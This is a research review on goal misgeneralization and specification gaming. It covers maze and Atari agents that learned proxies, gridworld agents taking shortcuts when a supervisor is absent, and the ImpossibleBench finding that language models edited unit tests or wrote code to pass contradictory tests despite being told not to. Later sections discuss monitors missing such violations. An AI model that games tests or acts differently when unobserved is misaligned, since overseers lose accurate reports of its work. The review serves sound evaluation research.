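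Being able to predict a policy's actions from a goal is weak evidence that it has that goal, though. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better a proposed goal predicts its actions than random guessing does. For a mouse choosing between left and right, always going to the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, going there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and choosing at random scores 0. They point out that any policy with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, an observer has to define the goal by outcomes in the world, not by the actions themselves.

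MacDermott and colleagues also found that a policy's score for reaching a target area fell as they enlarged the area, because more policies would do well by chance. The invisible coin also corrects for success by chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might, unlike a spurious one, keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes, but they leave this for future work.

CoinRun could be changed so that the only route to the right-hand end begins with a detour to the left. An agent whose goal is to reach the end should take the detour, while one that only moves right should get stuck. Failure would be ambiguous if the agent had never practised moving left, but success would be good evidence of a goal.

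The maze test already comes close to this. Each maze is different and has dead ends, so the way to the top-right corner can lead left or down for a while. An agent that only moved up and right would often get stuck, so one that reliably reaches the corner must be choosing its moves by where they lead. "Going to the corner" therefore describes its behavior better than any direction of movement does.

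Even so, an agent may have more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated, so it couldn't come across the cheese on its way to the corner.

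The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others, it went to the corner instead. It was more likely to go for cheese close to the point where the routes separated. A formula using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it follows.

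The experimenters also looked for these goals inside the network. Halfway through it, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activity marked where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move where the routes separated changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. By changing a single number in one channel, they could often send the agent towards a location they chose, though not to every part of the maze.

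This is stronger evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the agent changed course when the experimenters altered a signal for the cheese's location. It also suggests that this agent's trips to the corner weren't due to a general inability to find cheese, since the same network found it in most of the mazes.

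## Do agents cope when a familiar game is made easier?

Suppose someone speeds up the traffic in *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and a trained agent's score falls. We learn little about what the agent had learned, because faster cars would also hurt a player trying to do exactly what the designers intended. If someone stops the cars instead, a player trying to get the chicken across should do at least as well as before, so added difficulty can't explain a fall in the agent's score.

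Most earlier tests made games harder. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) found that DQN agents could not transfer their skill to more complex versions of their training games. Blüml and colleagues point out that such a failure may only mean that an agent adapts badly to a harder task. They therefore tested agents on simplifications, which they define as changes that do not lower people's scores.

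An easier game can still be unfamiliar, so a drop in performance may mean that the agent was confused, as with the hidden paddle in Pong. The definition of "easier" is also based on what is easy for people, who know things about roads and ladders that an agent doesn't.

### Editing a game's memory

The tests use HackAtari, software that changes a game by writing to the console's memory while the game runs. Delfosse and colleagues found that memory cells 77 to 86 in Freeway hold the cars' colours, so writing 0 to all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number to all of them makes the cars drive side by side.

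Some changes need only one write at the start of an episode, such as loading a different maze. Others need a write at every step, because the game would otherwise restore its own values. The frozen opponent in Pong works this way, and so does removing an enemy. By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games, including these:

- **Freeway, stopped cars:** the cars stand still, some of them in new positions.
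- **Kangaroo, no danger:** a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey without the usual monkeys and falling coconuts.
- **Frostbite, still ice:** the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, which now line up and stay put.
- **Seaquest, no enemies:** the player's submarine can rescue divers without meeting sharks or enemy submarines.
- **Space Invaders, shifted shields:** the player's shields move one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

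### Seventeen games

Blüml and colleagues tested the six algorithms that had faced the frozen Pong opponent on 17 games. The agents had trained on the unaltered games for 200 million frames each and received no further training. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version, ten for each of three random seeds. Trained C51 agents were publicly available for only 12 of the games. The paper's appendix lists 32 variations, between one and four per game, though the main text gives the number as 30 in one place.

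The paper measures performance change much as Beylier and colleagues did for recoloured bricks in Breakout, but it first subtracts the score of random play. If $L$ is a player's lead over random play in the same version of the game, then

$$PC = \frac{L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{ordinary}}}{|L_{\text{ordinary}}|}.$$

A value of −1 therefore means the player has dropped to the level of random play. In Pong, for example, random play scores −20.6 against either opponent. The DQN agents' score fell from 19 to −15, so their lead over random play shrank from 39.6 points to 5.6, a performance change of −0.86.

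For every algorithm, the trained agents did significantly worse across the whole set of variations than in the original games. The table gives average scores before and after seven of the changes, for three of the algorithms and for the people who later played the same versions.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
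| Frostbite, still ice | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
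| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

The Space Invaders result is especially informative because the enemies, rules and points all stayed the same. Moving the shields by three pixels still cut DQN agents' scores by nearly nine-tenths, and even a one-pixel shift reduced them to 1,314. The agents must have relied on the shields' exact position. PPO agents lost much less, so the new layout was not much harder to play.

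In Freeway, whether the agents failed depended on where the cars had stopped. PPO agents scored 8 in the version in the table but 39 in another version with stationary cars, which was better than they had done in moving traffic. MDQN agents scored close to 0 in the first version and 40 in the second. Stationary cars alone therefore don't explain the failure. The agents may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which would leave them stuck beside a parked one. Watching where the chicken stops would test this.

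Agents sometimes benefited from an easier game. In *Star Gunner*, a shooting game, DQN agents scored 59,269 normally and 235,031 when the flying enemies stayed still. IMPALA's score rose about fivefold. These gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that deep agents show a "global incapacity" to adapt to simplifications, though gains this large were rare.

### Why IMPALA still looked superhuman

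IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. But its average human-normalised score over all 17 changed games stayed above the level of professional players, because it had started so high. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, for instance, its score fell from 303 to 76, which is still above the professional reference score of 30.5, though that score was set in the ordinary game.

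The method of averaging also helped. Blüml and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging the rest. This keeps a few extremely high scores from distorting the average, but it also means that IMPALA's scores of 0 in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest had little influence on its average. Checking whether an agent ever fails badly requires looking at each game separately.

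According to the paper's main text, IMPALA was the only one of these algorithms to use a more complex network, which might help explain why it held up better. But the appendix describes an IMPALA-style network for the PPO agents too. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference.

### People in the same games

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each to one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and could earn up to £3 more by playing well. The paper reports 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the researchers kept 128 in the analysis, about eight or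 nine per game, after excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems.

People's scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and more modestly in two others. They fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

In Bank Heist, the player robs banks while avoiding the police. The changed version replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, but gives a larger reward for each successful robbery. Whether this helps or hurts a player may depend on how well they drive. People's average lead over random play fell by about 5%, while agents trained with each of the five available algorithms scored 0.

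In Ms. Pac-Man, people's lead over random play fell by 37% when the maze had a different layout. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze. If they had learned routes, they were relying on a shortcut too. The agents lost between 67% and 98% of their lead, but they had scored much higher than people in the original maze. People scored 674 in the new maze, about the same as DQN and IMPALA and less than half of MDQN's 1,412.

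The paper calls all 15 changes simplifications, but these two don't meet its own definition. By contrast, in the smaller, earlier study that introduced HackAtari, people's average score rose from 4,592 to 6,149 when the maze changed, although their scores varied so much that the rise may have been chance.

### Was the comparison fair?

People had 15 minutes to learn the changed game, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. A person could try something else after a bad first attempt, but an agent had to repeat its mistake in all 30 episodes. A game of Freeway lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds, so a participant could finish six in the time allowed. The researchers summarised each person's games with an interquartile mean, which would often discard a poor first attempt. Comparing only people's first games with the agents' scores would be fairer.

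Participants also played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original. Some of their improvement may have come from that practice, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. A control group that played the original game in the final 15 minutes would show how much people improved without the change to the game.

The human players also had instructions to help them, while the agents had only the screen. The sample page for Freeway explains the aim of the game and the controls, and states that all the cars are stopped.

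The performance-change formula also makes beginners' improvements look large. In Pong, people's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which counts as a 55% gain because they had started only 5.4 points above random play. IMPALA's change was −10%, yet it beat the frozen opponent by 6 points, while people lost by 12. In Asterix, replacing the hero with Obelix raised even random play from 219 points to 2,063, so the new version seems to award far more points for the same actions. If it multiplied everyone's points by the same factor, a player with unchanged skill would appear to improve by more than 800%. Subtracting the random score doesn't correct for this.

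Letting the agents learn during the test would make the conditions more equal, but their scores would then depend largely on how quickly they learned and would no longer show what they had learned in the original game. At 60 frames per second, a 15-minute test gives them 54,000 frames to learn from, compared with the 200 million on which they had trained.

So the study supports the claim that people adapt to these changes much better than the agents do, under conditions that favoured people. It doesn't show that people would have done as well on a first attempt without instructions. The falls in the agents' scores don't depend on the human comparison, which was included only to show that the changed games weren't harder.

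### Agents trained in the easier games

Another way to check whether a changed game is playable is to train agents in it from the start. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in *HackAtari*, using 10 million frames of training and three random seeds. The second and third columns below show the same agents, trained in the original game.

| Change | Original game | Changed game | Agents trained in the changed game |
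|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO could learn to play the changed versions of the first five games well, so the original agents scored lower because of what they had learned. This is true even of one-armed Boxing, which people found harder than the original. PPO could also learn to play the new Ms. Pac-Man maze about as well as the old one, which is useful because the human evidence for that maze is mixed.

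Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are different, because PPO agents scored 0 even after training in the changed games. People's average scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200 in Kangaroo and from 7,320 to 50,000 in Donkey Kong. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, so they had not learned to do it. Removing the monkeys makes Kangaroo easier for a person who already knows that the kangaroo should climb to her joey. But it also removes the points for punching monkeys, so an agent that learns only from points has to reach a distant reward by chance before it can learn anything.

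The agents' scores of zero in Kangaroo therefore show that they had not learned to reach the joey. But the scores are poor evidence that the agents had chosen a shortcut over the intended strategy, since PPO didn't find that strategy even when the monkeys were gone. A better test would keep some rewards for progress along the route to the joey.

### Do agents do better when they see objects?

Most of these agents play from pixels. If they depend on irrelevant details of the picture, a cleaner description of the objects on the screen might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that receive such descriptions, including SCoBots, the agents with readable rules that had used the opponent's paddle in Pong.

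SCoBots lost the least of all the agents in the main comparison, about 20% overall, and they lost less than 30% in 9 of 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected them, as one would expect, and their Freeway score rose from 30 to 41 when the cars were stopped. But in some games their scores were low to begin with. They scored 21 in ordinary Breakout, where PPO agents playing from pixels scored 391. In each of three changed Ms. Pac-Man mazes they scored exactly 90, less than half of what random play earned, so they evidently hadn't learned to find their way around a maze even though they see the ghosts and the player as separate objects.

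In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, blacking out everything in the picture except the objects. One version, object masks, keeps each object's normal appearance. Another, planes, gives the network a separate black-and-white picture for each type of object. They trained PPO agents on these pictures and compared them with agents that received ordinary pixels or a list of object properties.

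In Pong, every type of agent scored a perfect 21 against the usual opponent. Against the frozen opponent, agents using ordinary pixels scored −4, those using planes scored 12, those using object masks scored 20, and those using the list scored −21. All of the agents still had information about the opponent's position, so hiding it cannot explain why the masked agents did well. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the type of network matters. The network used for pictures looks for patterns within small areas, and the ball comes right next to the agent's paddle while the opponent is far away. In a list of numbers, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's.

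Results for planes varied a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −1 to 20, which suggests that some agents followed the ball and others still depended on the opponent.

Blacking out the background can also create a weakness. In *River Raid*, a jet flies up a winding river and must not hit the banks. Agents with the background masked couldn't see the banks, but they scored about 8,000 points, as did agents that saw ordinary pixels. When the river was straightened, the agents using ordinary pixels lost about 15% of their score, while the masked agents lost nearly two-thirds. The masked agents had probably learned to infer where the banks were from the objects or from the river's usual course, and neither was reliable once the river was straight.

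The same study found that masks protected agents well against visual changes but much less against changes in how a game worked, such as new traffic patterns in Freeway. A later journal article, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), examines in more detail the use of a separate picture for each type of object. It concludes that these pictures substantially improve performance in changed games, with little loss in the original ones. Agents given both the pictures and the ordinary pixels were also more robust and learned faster than agents given pixels alone. This combination is appealing because the agent can still see the banks in River Raid.

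### Rebuilding the games

HackAtari can change only what the game stores in memory. It can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, because their positions are fixed in the program. To get around this, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games as editable code. Experimenters can now move the ladders, replace the pictures of objects or change what earns points, often with a few lines of code.

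The new games also run on graphics processors, so large experiments take much less time. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one processor, and all the evaluations in changed games took about two hours of processor time.

These are new programs, so they may differ from the originals in small ways. The researchers had language models compare the code with the game manuals, and people then checked the results against the original games. The researchers also confirmed that PPO learned at a similar pace in both versions. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts in the old and new versions.

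The researchers then repeated the robustness tests on 15 games: *Asteroids*, *Beam Rider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Freeway*, *Frostbite*, *Gravitar*, *Kangaroo*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Phoenix*, *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Skiing* and *Tennis*. PPO agents trained in the unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three random seeds, and then played ten episodes per seed in each changed version. The agents performed worse under most of the changes, including some simplifications, and rarely improved. In several games, replacing the pictures of objects ruined the agents' play even though the rules stayed the same.

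This extends the earlier finding to newly trained agents and a wider range of changes, although the two research teams share members. Training also differed in that sticky actions were switched off in JAXtari, which may have made it easier for agents to succeed by memorising moves. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't establish which changed games are easier for a human player.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the task itself. For example, JAXtari has a version of Seaquest that penalises shooting, so an agent that had perfectly learned the original goal would do badly. A tiny paddle in Breakout keeps the goal but makes it harder to achieve, and replacing the chicken in Freeway with a frog changes only how the game looks. The researchers recommend reporting these categories separately. Their headline averages combine many kinds of change, so they are better evidence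 that agents are sensitive to change in general than that agents rely on any particular shortcut.

Some of the new changes could test for particular shortcuts. One flips the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo from left to right. An agent that has learned to look for ladders should walk to the new positions, while one that has memorised a route should walk to the old ones and try to climb there.

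## Can changed environments expose specification gaming?

Moving the cheese exposed the mouse that was seeking the corner, but it wouldn't expose the one that steps on and off the cheese's square to collect points. That mouse would do the same thing on the new square, and its score would stay high because the reward function rewards exactly that behavior.

The tester therefore needs to check the intended outcome without relying on the reward. The simplest way is to measure that outcome separately, for example by recording whether the mouse ever stops on the cheese. If gaming and good work look the same, the tester can instead build a situation where the agent can earn the reward only by violating the designers' intention.

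### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to climb from the bottom floor to her joey at the top, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues report that an agent can collect more points by punching monkeys than by climbing, and that agents tend to learn to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

Discounting further reduces the incentive to reach the joey. These agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 300 steps away counts for only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of its value. Delfosse and colleagues trained the PPO agents in *JAXtari*, the rebuilt set of Atari games, with a common simplification that records every positive reward as 1, so a punch earned as much as a rescue. The *JAXtari* agents found the same shortcut, but the simplification can't be the only cause, because the earlier agents trained without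 it.

The researchers compared the game's score with the share of levels that agents completed. The SCoBots are the agents with readable rules.

| Agent | Average score | Human-normalised score | Completes the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBot, game's reward only | 2,777 | 0.91 | No |
| SCoBot, with an added reward | 4,050 | 1.34 | Yes, 100% |
| Deep agent (PPO) | 790 | 0.25 | No |

The first SCoBot scores almost as high as a human player, but its level completion shows that it isn't pursuing the game's intended goal.

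Delfosse and colleagues describe the added reward as based on the distance to the joey. Their code rewards the agent for following the zigzag route to the top, moving right on the bottom floor, left on the next floor and so on, and gives a smaller reward for moving up. Pacing back and forth earns no net reward, because a step in the wrong direction subtracts as much as a step in the right direction adds.

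The added reward may not fully explain the 100% completion rate. The researchers also removed some of these agents' inputs and several joystick actions, including every action that combined a punch with a direction. The new reward could also create another shortcut, since an agent might learn which way to walk on each floor without looking for a ladder. Swapping the ladders, as *JAXtari* allows, would test for this.

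The scores also make it less clear that the first SCoBot was gaming the reward. SCoBots that reached the joey earned more points than those that didn't, so the ones that fell short weren't getting the most out of the reward as written. Blüml and colleagues provide better evidence that fighting is a good way to earn points. Their PPO agents trained for ten times as long as the SCoBots that finished the level and scored more than three times as much. The PPO agents scored nothing without the monkeys and coconuts, so their points had depended on enemies. But those scores don't show how often the agents reached the joey in the ordinary game.

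The zero scores without monkeys also suggest that the agents had never learned the route to the joey, so the failure in Kangaroo probably reflects both a badly chosen reward and a missing skill. The trained agents may instead have been waiting for monkeys, since their policies could no longer change.

Removing the monkeys takes away the choice between punching them and finishing the level, so it can't show which an agent would choose if it were able to do both. Researchers could test this by training the SCoBots that had learned to finish the level further on the game's own reward. If they went back to punching, the reward would clearly be at fault.

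*JAXtari* also has a version of Kangaroo that penalises punching, but in a zero-shot test the agent has not trained with the penalty, so it plays the same way and only its score changes. Another version starts the kangaroo on the second floor, which would show whether an agent can finish the climb from there.

Agents can also game the rewards that researchers add as fixes. In *Skiing*, the player should pass between pairs of flags as quickly as possible. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for agents without added rewards and −4,336 for people.

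### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a collection of environments, none larger than 10 by 10 squares. Each has an ordinary reward $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which it never observes. $R^*$ measures whether the agent achieves its objective and does so safely. In some of the environments, $R$ and $R^*$ are identical.

In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal but a box blocks the direct path. If it pushes the box straight down, the box ends up in a corner and can never come out again. The agent can instead go around and push the box sideways. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box, but the hidden score does. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives these totals:

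| Route | Reward $R$ | Hidden score $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Go around and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

The agent loses a point for each step, so the careful route, which is two steps longer, scores two points lower. An agent that maximises $R$ will push the box into the corner, and an evaluator who looks only at $R$ will rank it above the careful agent. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for the trapped box, which reverses the ranking.

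A low hidden score $R^*$ doesn't always mean that an agent acted unsafely. An agent that stands still does no damage in these environments, but it can score lower than an agent that reaches the goal unsafely, because $R^*$ also counts success. The difference $R - R^*$ is more informative here because it isolates the penalty for the box.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran language-model agents in several of these environments. The averages below are over five random seeds.

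| Environment | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Absent supervisor | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Off switch | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the box environment, the average gap was 9.5 points. If the penalty was 10 points, as in the worked example, the agents trapped the box in nearly every episode. But their average visible reward was 32.3, well below the 43 that the careful route would have earned, so it's hard to argue that they trapped the box to save two steps. They may simply have ignored where it went. The hidden score shows that the side effect occurred, but it isn't enough to determine the cause.

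The absent-supervisor environment penalises a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalises it. The 13.5-point gap between reward and hidden score therefore means agents often took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

The off-switch result looks much better. On its way to the goal, the agent crosses a square that freezes it in half of all episodes. It can avoid this by detouring to press a button that disables the interruption, but the designers don't want it to. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the direct route earns 42 points when nothing interrupts the agent, and the detour earns 38. The language-model agents' hidden score of 41.3 suggests that they almost always took the direct route.

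They gave up a lot of reward by doing so, averaging −1.6 points when pressing the button would have earned about 38 every time. This is some evidence that they weren't simply maximising reward. However, the direct route is also the shortest, so an agent that headed for the goal and never learned what the button did would get the same result. A version with the button on the direct path and a longer way around it would distinguish between these explanations.

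Designers of a tiny grid environment can write down every outcome they care about, but nobody has a complete $R^*$ for most real tasks. Anyone who did could use it as the reward. For programming tasks, researchers have instead made the score conflict directly with the instructions.

### Tests that contradict the task

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and in programming the reward can come from unit tests. A unit test runs the model's program on an example and checks whether it gives the expected answer. A model can pass by writing a correct program or by satisfying the checks in a way nobody wanted, and an ordinary benchmark counts both as successes.

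*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that a correct program fails. In one task, the model has to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. For one example the right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3, so a program that follows the description fails. A model that passes must have departed from the description, so its cheating rate is the share of altered tasks it passes, which ideally is zero.

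Each task has two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input, so an ordinary program can't pass both, even if the model treats the tests as the real specification.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 bugs in real software with many files. A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that both the known correct solution and the unchanged code failed each altered test, and they discarded 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones as a result. They couldn't run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions, so a few of those tasks may not be impossible.

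The experiment tested eight models that were current in 2025. They could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts, with feedback on which tests had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally passed more often, although the newer Claude models (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them without doing what the description asked.

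The wording of the instructions could greatly affect how often models passed the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks. The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests. GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1%, while that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording had no statistically significant effect on models' performance on the original tasks.

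Instructions mattered less on SWE-bench, where letting the models stop had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the models were told to stop if they found a flawed test, but the program kept them working for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the task by flagging it for a human. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

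| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | not given | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect |

The OpenAI models therefore committed most of their violations only when they were made to continue. This doesn't excuse the violations, since a model could have kept submitting a correct program and let it fail. But the 54% figure for GPT-5 was measured under a particular kind of pressure and isn't a fixed property of the model.

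### Violation or misreading?

When a description and a test disagree, a programmer might reasonably decide that the test is right, because the description could be out of date or the test might reflect what the customer wants. A high pass rate under loose instructions is therefore weak evidence of gaming, especially when the model is also told to pass every test.

Zhong and colleagues' second version of the instructions dropped that request, and GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the tasks. However, this version didn't tell the models what to do about a contradiction. The strict version did, so a model that noticed the contradiction had no good reason to choose the test. GPT-5 passed only 1% of the LiveCodeBench tasks under the strict version, which shows that it could usually recognise a contradiction and follow the instruction when the whole problem was in front of it. On SWE-bench,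 where a task can involve many files, it may have missed some of the contradictions.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name when both the old and new names were present. The model followed the test and said this would keep the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up this justification or misunderstood the task.

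Hiding the tests shows how often models pass by accident, much as making the coin invisible did in CoinRun. When models couldn't see the tests, their pass rate on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. This doesn't rule out honest misreading, because a model that treats a test as a clarification of the task also has to see the test.

How a model passed is better evidence of specification gaming, because every version of the instructions prohibited changing the tests, and it is hard to break that rule by misunderstanding what the program should do. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their passes. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of these tasks overall, so it probably broke the rule in about 40% of them. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, so less of their behaviour can be classified as breaking this rule. Another language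 model sorted the passes by method, which adds some uncertainty to these figures.

A low cheating rate can also be misleading, because a model needs some skill to pass contradictory tests. Models passed the impossible version more often when the original task was easy. GPT-4.1 passed conflicting SWE-bench tasks only 13 times across two set-ups. It may have followed the instructions, or tried to get around them and failed. Counting attempts as well as successes would help distinguish these explanations.

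### Gaming that nobody set up

A conflict test can provoke only the kind of gaming that its designers had in mind. Zhong and colleagues mention that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had caught o3 interfering with how a task measured running time. Changing the expected answers in a unit test wouldn't reveal this behaviour. The hidden scores in the gridworlds are similarly limited because they count only the side effects their designers specified.

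Impossible tasks also give little direct information about tests that are correct but incomplete. A test suite that checks only five examples may not contradict the description, but a model can pass it by handling those five and ignoring the rest of the description. A second set of correct tests that the model never sees would detect this and serve as a rough version of $R^*$ for programming.

Another approach is to have a second model monitor the first by reading the record of what it did. The tester doesn't have to choose a particular conflict in advance, but does need to know how reliable the monitor is. Impossible tasks help measure this because every pass is a known violation. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some of the cases the monitors missed, the tested model had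 given a plausible reason for its choice, as in the example about outdated names.

The monitors also flagged some solutions to the unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues examined some of these by hand and found that most were real violations, including edited tests. Models therefore game ordinary programming tasks too, though probably much less often than the impossible ones, since ordinary tasks can also be solved legitimately.

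## What decides which proxy an agent learns, and can training remove it?

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse can find it by learning only to go to the corner. Occasionally moving the cheese during training can keep the mouse from relying on the corner, but the amount of variety an agent needs differs a lot between games.

### How many exceptions does it take?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and moving it more often increased this further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000.

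In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and widened that region from size 1, the corner itself, to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since even a small region makes "go to the corner" an imperfect rule.

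Abdel Sadek and colleagues later trained agents in three small maze games of their own. In 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior. They then tested the agents on 256 levels of that kind.

| Game | Proxy | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Going to the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting too many keys | about 10% |
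| Cheese on a dish | Going to the dish | about 1% |

With smaller shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the test levels, so they had kept their skills.

The two maze experiments suggest that how far the cheese is from the corner matters, as well as how often it is away from the corner. With a five-by-five region, the cheese is outside the exact corner in most mazes, but an agent can still find it by heading for the corner and searching nearby. When the cheese can be anywhere, that strategy often fails, and about one such maze in ten was enough to stop agents relying on the corner. The experiments used different mazes and networks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

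It is also unclear why 2% exceptions were enough in CoinRun but 1% were too few in the corner maze. A mouse that always seeks the corner loses very little reward when exceptions are this rare. Whether training corrects such a small loss of reward probably depends on the algorithm, the length of training and how hard the intended goal is to learn. In the dish game, training for much longer made agents slightly more robust.

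### Which features do agents follow?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the network learns the relevant feature more easily or because the agent achieves the proxy more often. In the keys-and-chests game, for example, they suggest that the agent succeeded at collecting keys more often than at opening chests. But a designer can't use this explanation to predict whether an agent trained to reach a red cross will go for other crosses or other red things.

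Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in eight-by-eight mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black. Some agents trained on a single goal and others on one goal and then another, for 3 million steps per goal. Some mazes contained a second object that had no effect on the reward.

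The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 24 objects, which included green ones and two shapes that had never been goals, made 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for more than 8 million episodes in all.

They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score, as chess ratings do for players. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

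$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

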